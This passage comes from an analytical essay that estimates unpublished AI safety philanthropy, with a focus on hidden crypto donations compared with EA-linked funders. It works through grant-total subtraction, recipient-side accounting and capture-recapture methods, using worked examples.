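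Moskovitz and Tuna also held Anthropic shares, which, according to Pollard, they moved into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. This is a transfer of wealth, like their earlier ones into Good Ventures, so only the nonprofit's grants should count as giving, and only those that Coefficient Giving hasn't already included.

### Subtracting listed grants from a stated total

The simplest way to estimate unpublished giving is to subtract a funder's published grants from its stated total. This works well for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose payout chart includes 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, that are missing from its database. The missing grants average about $40,000, close to the average of about $44,000 for the listed ones, so poor record-keeping is a better explanation than secrecy.

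This method assumes that both numbers cover the same causes and period, and that both count promises or both count payments. The two LTFF totals meet these conditions because they come from the same organisation's records of the same fund. AISTOF's figures match less well. Subtracting its $4.2 million in itemised grants from the $30 million or more it has raised suggests roughly $26 million or more in unpublished grants, but some of that money may not have been granted yet.

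The estimate of Coefficient Giving's unpublished giving in 2025 could be anywhere from $27 million to minus $58 million, because it is unclear which grants the stated total covers. The negative values are impossible, since unpublished giving can't be less than zero.

Even when two large totals use the same definitions, a small percentage error in either one can cause a large percentage error in the difference between them. If a funder's true total is $400 million and its published total is 5% too high, the estimate of its unpublished giving will be $20 million too high, which may be more than the unpublished giving itself.

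The method also works only for funders willing to state a total, as Longview has done. Anonymous donors with crypto wallets have not, so the method will find hidden EA money much more often than hidden crypto money, even if the two are equally common.

### Working backwards from the recipients

Researchers can estimate unannounced gifts by adding up what laboratories received and subtracting every grant they can match to a funder. Suppose a laboratory reports $12 million in contributions for the year and funders' lists account for $9 million of it. The other $3 million came from unpublished gifts, unless a funder dated one of its grants to a different year.

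FAR.AI, for example, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters but doesn't say how much each committed. They are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown's CSET and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies.

Other records help estimate how much each funder gave. Schmidt Sciences spent about $10 million on 27 AI safety projects in its 2025 programme, and SFF recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants, so both averaged under $400,000 per grant. The AI Safety Fund began with a little over $10 million for all its recipients. If FAR.AI received average grants from the first two and, as a very high estimate, $10 million from the third, about $19 million would have come from Coefficient Giving, CSET and any funders FAR.AI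 didn't name. If Coefficient Giving listed only $12 million for FAR.AI, the remaining $7 million would be worth investigating.

It might still have an ordinary explanation. FAR.AI's total consists of commitments, which it planned to use to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, so some of the money could be for 2026 or later. There could also be smaller supporters besides the "principal supporters."

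Recipients' accounts are more reliable than announcements but contain less information about donors. US charities report their largest donors to the tax authority, and most can remove the names from the public copy. Their tax returns separate cash from noncash gifts, so Buterin's $665.9 million is visible in FLI's figures for 2021. But a charity that receives crypto through a donor-advised fund may record an ordinary cash grant from the organization that hosts the fund.

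This approach has a large advantage for the comparison with crypto because a recipient's total includes gifts from donors who keep their names and wallets secret. It assumes that the recipients' reports are complete and that no recipient passes money to another on the list. It misses individuals and new groups that publish no accounts, which are the kind of recipients a small crypto gift might support.

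### Comparing two incomplete lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many grants two lists both missed. All the numbers in this part are invented.

Suppose one list has 120 grants, another has 50, and 30 grants appear on both. The first list contains 30 of the second list's 50 grants, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the grants that exist, there must be 200 of them:

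estimated total = 120 × 50 ÷ 30 = 200

The two lists together contain 140 different grants (120 + 50 − 30), so 60 are on neither.

The estimate is right only if appearing on one list makes a grant no more or less likely to appear on the other. Large grants tend to appear on both, because funders and recipients publicize them and journalists write about them. Suppose there are 200 grants, 40 large and 160 small. The first list has all 40 large grants and 80 small ones, and the second has 30 large and 20 small. If chance alone decides which small grants appear on both, 10 of them will, along with the 30 large ones. The estimated total is then 120 × 50 ÷ 40 = 150. The two lists together contain 130 different grants, so the estimate implies that 20 are missing, although the true number is 70.

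Calculating the estimate separately for large and small grants fixes the error in this example. The estimates are 40 × 30 ÷ 30 = 40 large grants and 80 × 20 ÷ 10 = 160 small ones, which add up to the correct total of 200. Real grants would need more than two size groups, and the smallest groups might have too few matches for a useful estimate.

Shared sources cause the same kind of error. Trace imports the lists of Coefficient Giving, SFF and several others, so nearly every grant on SFF's list should also be in Trace. If all 50 grants on a second list came from the same records as the first, the formula would give a total of 120 × 50 ÷ 50 = 120, with no grants missing from the first list. It would be better to compare grants that funders published with grants that recipients disclosed independently. Trace has both kinds, and *Announcing Trace* offers all of Trace's grants for download, so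 a researcher could separate them by source and remove the lump-sum estimates.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. A list of crypto gifts from blockchain records and a list of EA grants might share only two entries because they cover different donors. The formula would then give an estimate of 120 × 50 ÷ 2, or 3,000 grants, most of which don't exist. Missed matches also raise the estimate, but by less. If a compiler misses five of the original 30 matches because the lists spell a laboratory's name differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 240.

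The result is also a number of grants, while this question is about dollars. Sixty missing grants of $50,000 come to $3 million, but one missing grant the size of Resolution's would be $160 million. A gift that the donor has made sure can't appear on any list has no chance of being in either catch, so the method can't count it.

### How much hidden crypto money would close the gap

FLI's spending of $46.2 million in 2025 was $363 million less than Coefficient Giving's listed AI grants. Small gifts could hardly make up the difference. At $50,000 each, closing the gap would take about 7,300 gifts in one year, more than the roughly 4,900 grants Trace has from all its donors over all the years it covers.

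More generous assumptions about crypto giving narrow the gap but don't close it. If Tallinn and Macroscopic count as crypto donors because of the source of their wealth, the gap is $298 million. If every dollar that Longview and AISTOF directed in 2025 also came from crypto fortunes, which is very unlikely, it falls to about $223 million. To close the remaining gap, gifts from anonymous wallets would have to total that much, in addition to every crypto-derived gift with a figure.

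A few very large donors could account for a further $223 million in unpublished giving, since Buterin alone gave FLI cryptocurrency valued at $665.9 million in 2021. But their gifts would be hard to hide, because the sum is more than seven times what FAR.AI raised in its record of 2025 commitments, and organisations that spend that much hire staff, file returns and publish research. A donor could put the whole amount in an endowment or a donor-advised fund where nobody would notice it, but it wouldn't yet count as part of a year's giving.

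If a laboratory publishes a wallet address for donations, anyone can add up what arrives there, even when every sender is anonymous. The total would be a minimum, because exchanges and donation services often create a new address for each gift.

Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy leaves $205 million to $505 million of 2024 giving unexplained, which is the best reason for doubt. Crypto donors would have matched Coefficient Giving's $168 million that year if they had supplied 82% of the low figure or 33% of the high one. But Coefficient Giving probably knew about private gifts from the donors it advises, and those donors are a more likely source of the unexplained money than unknown crypto holders.
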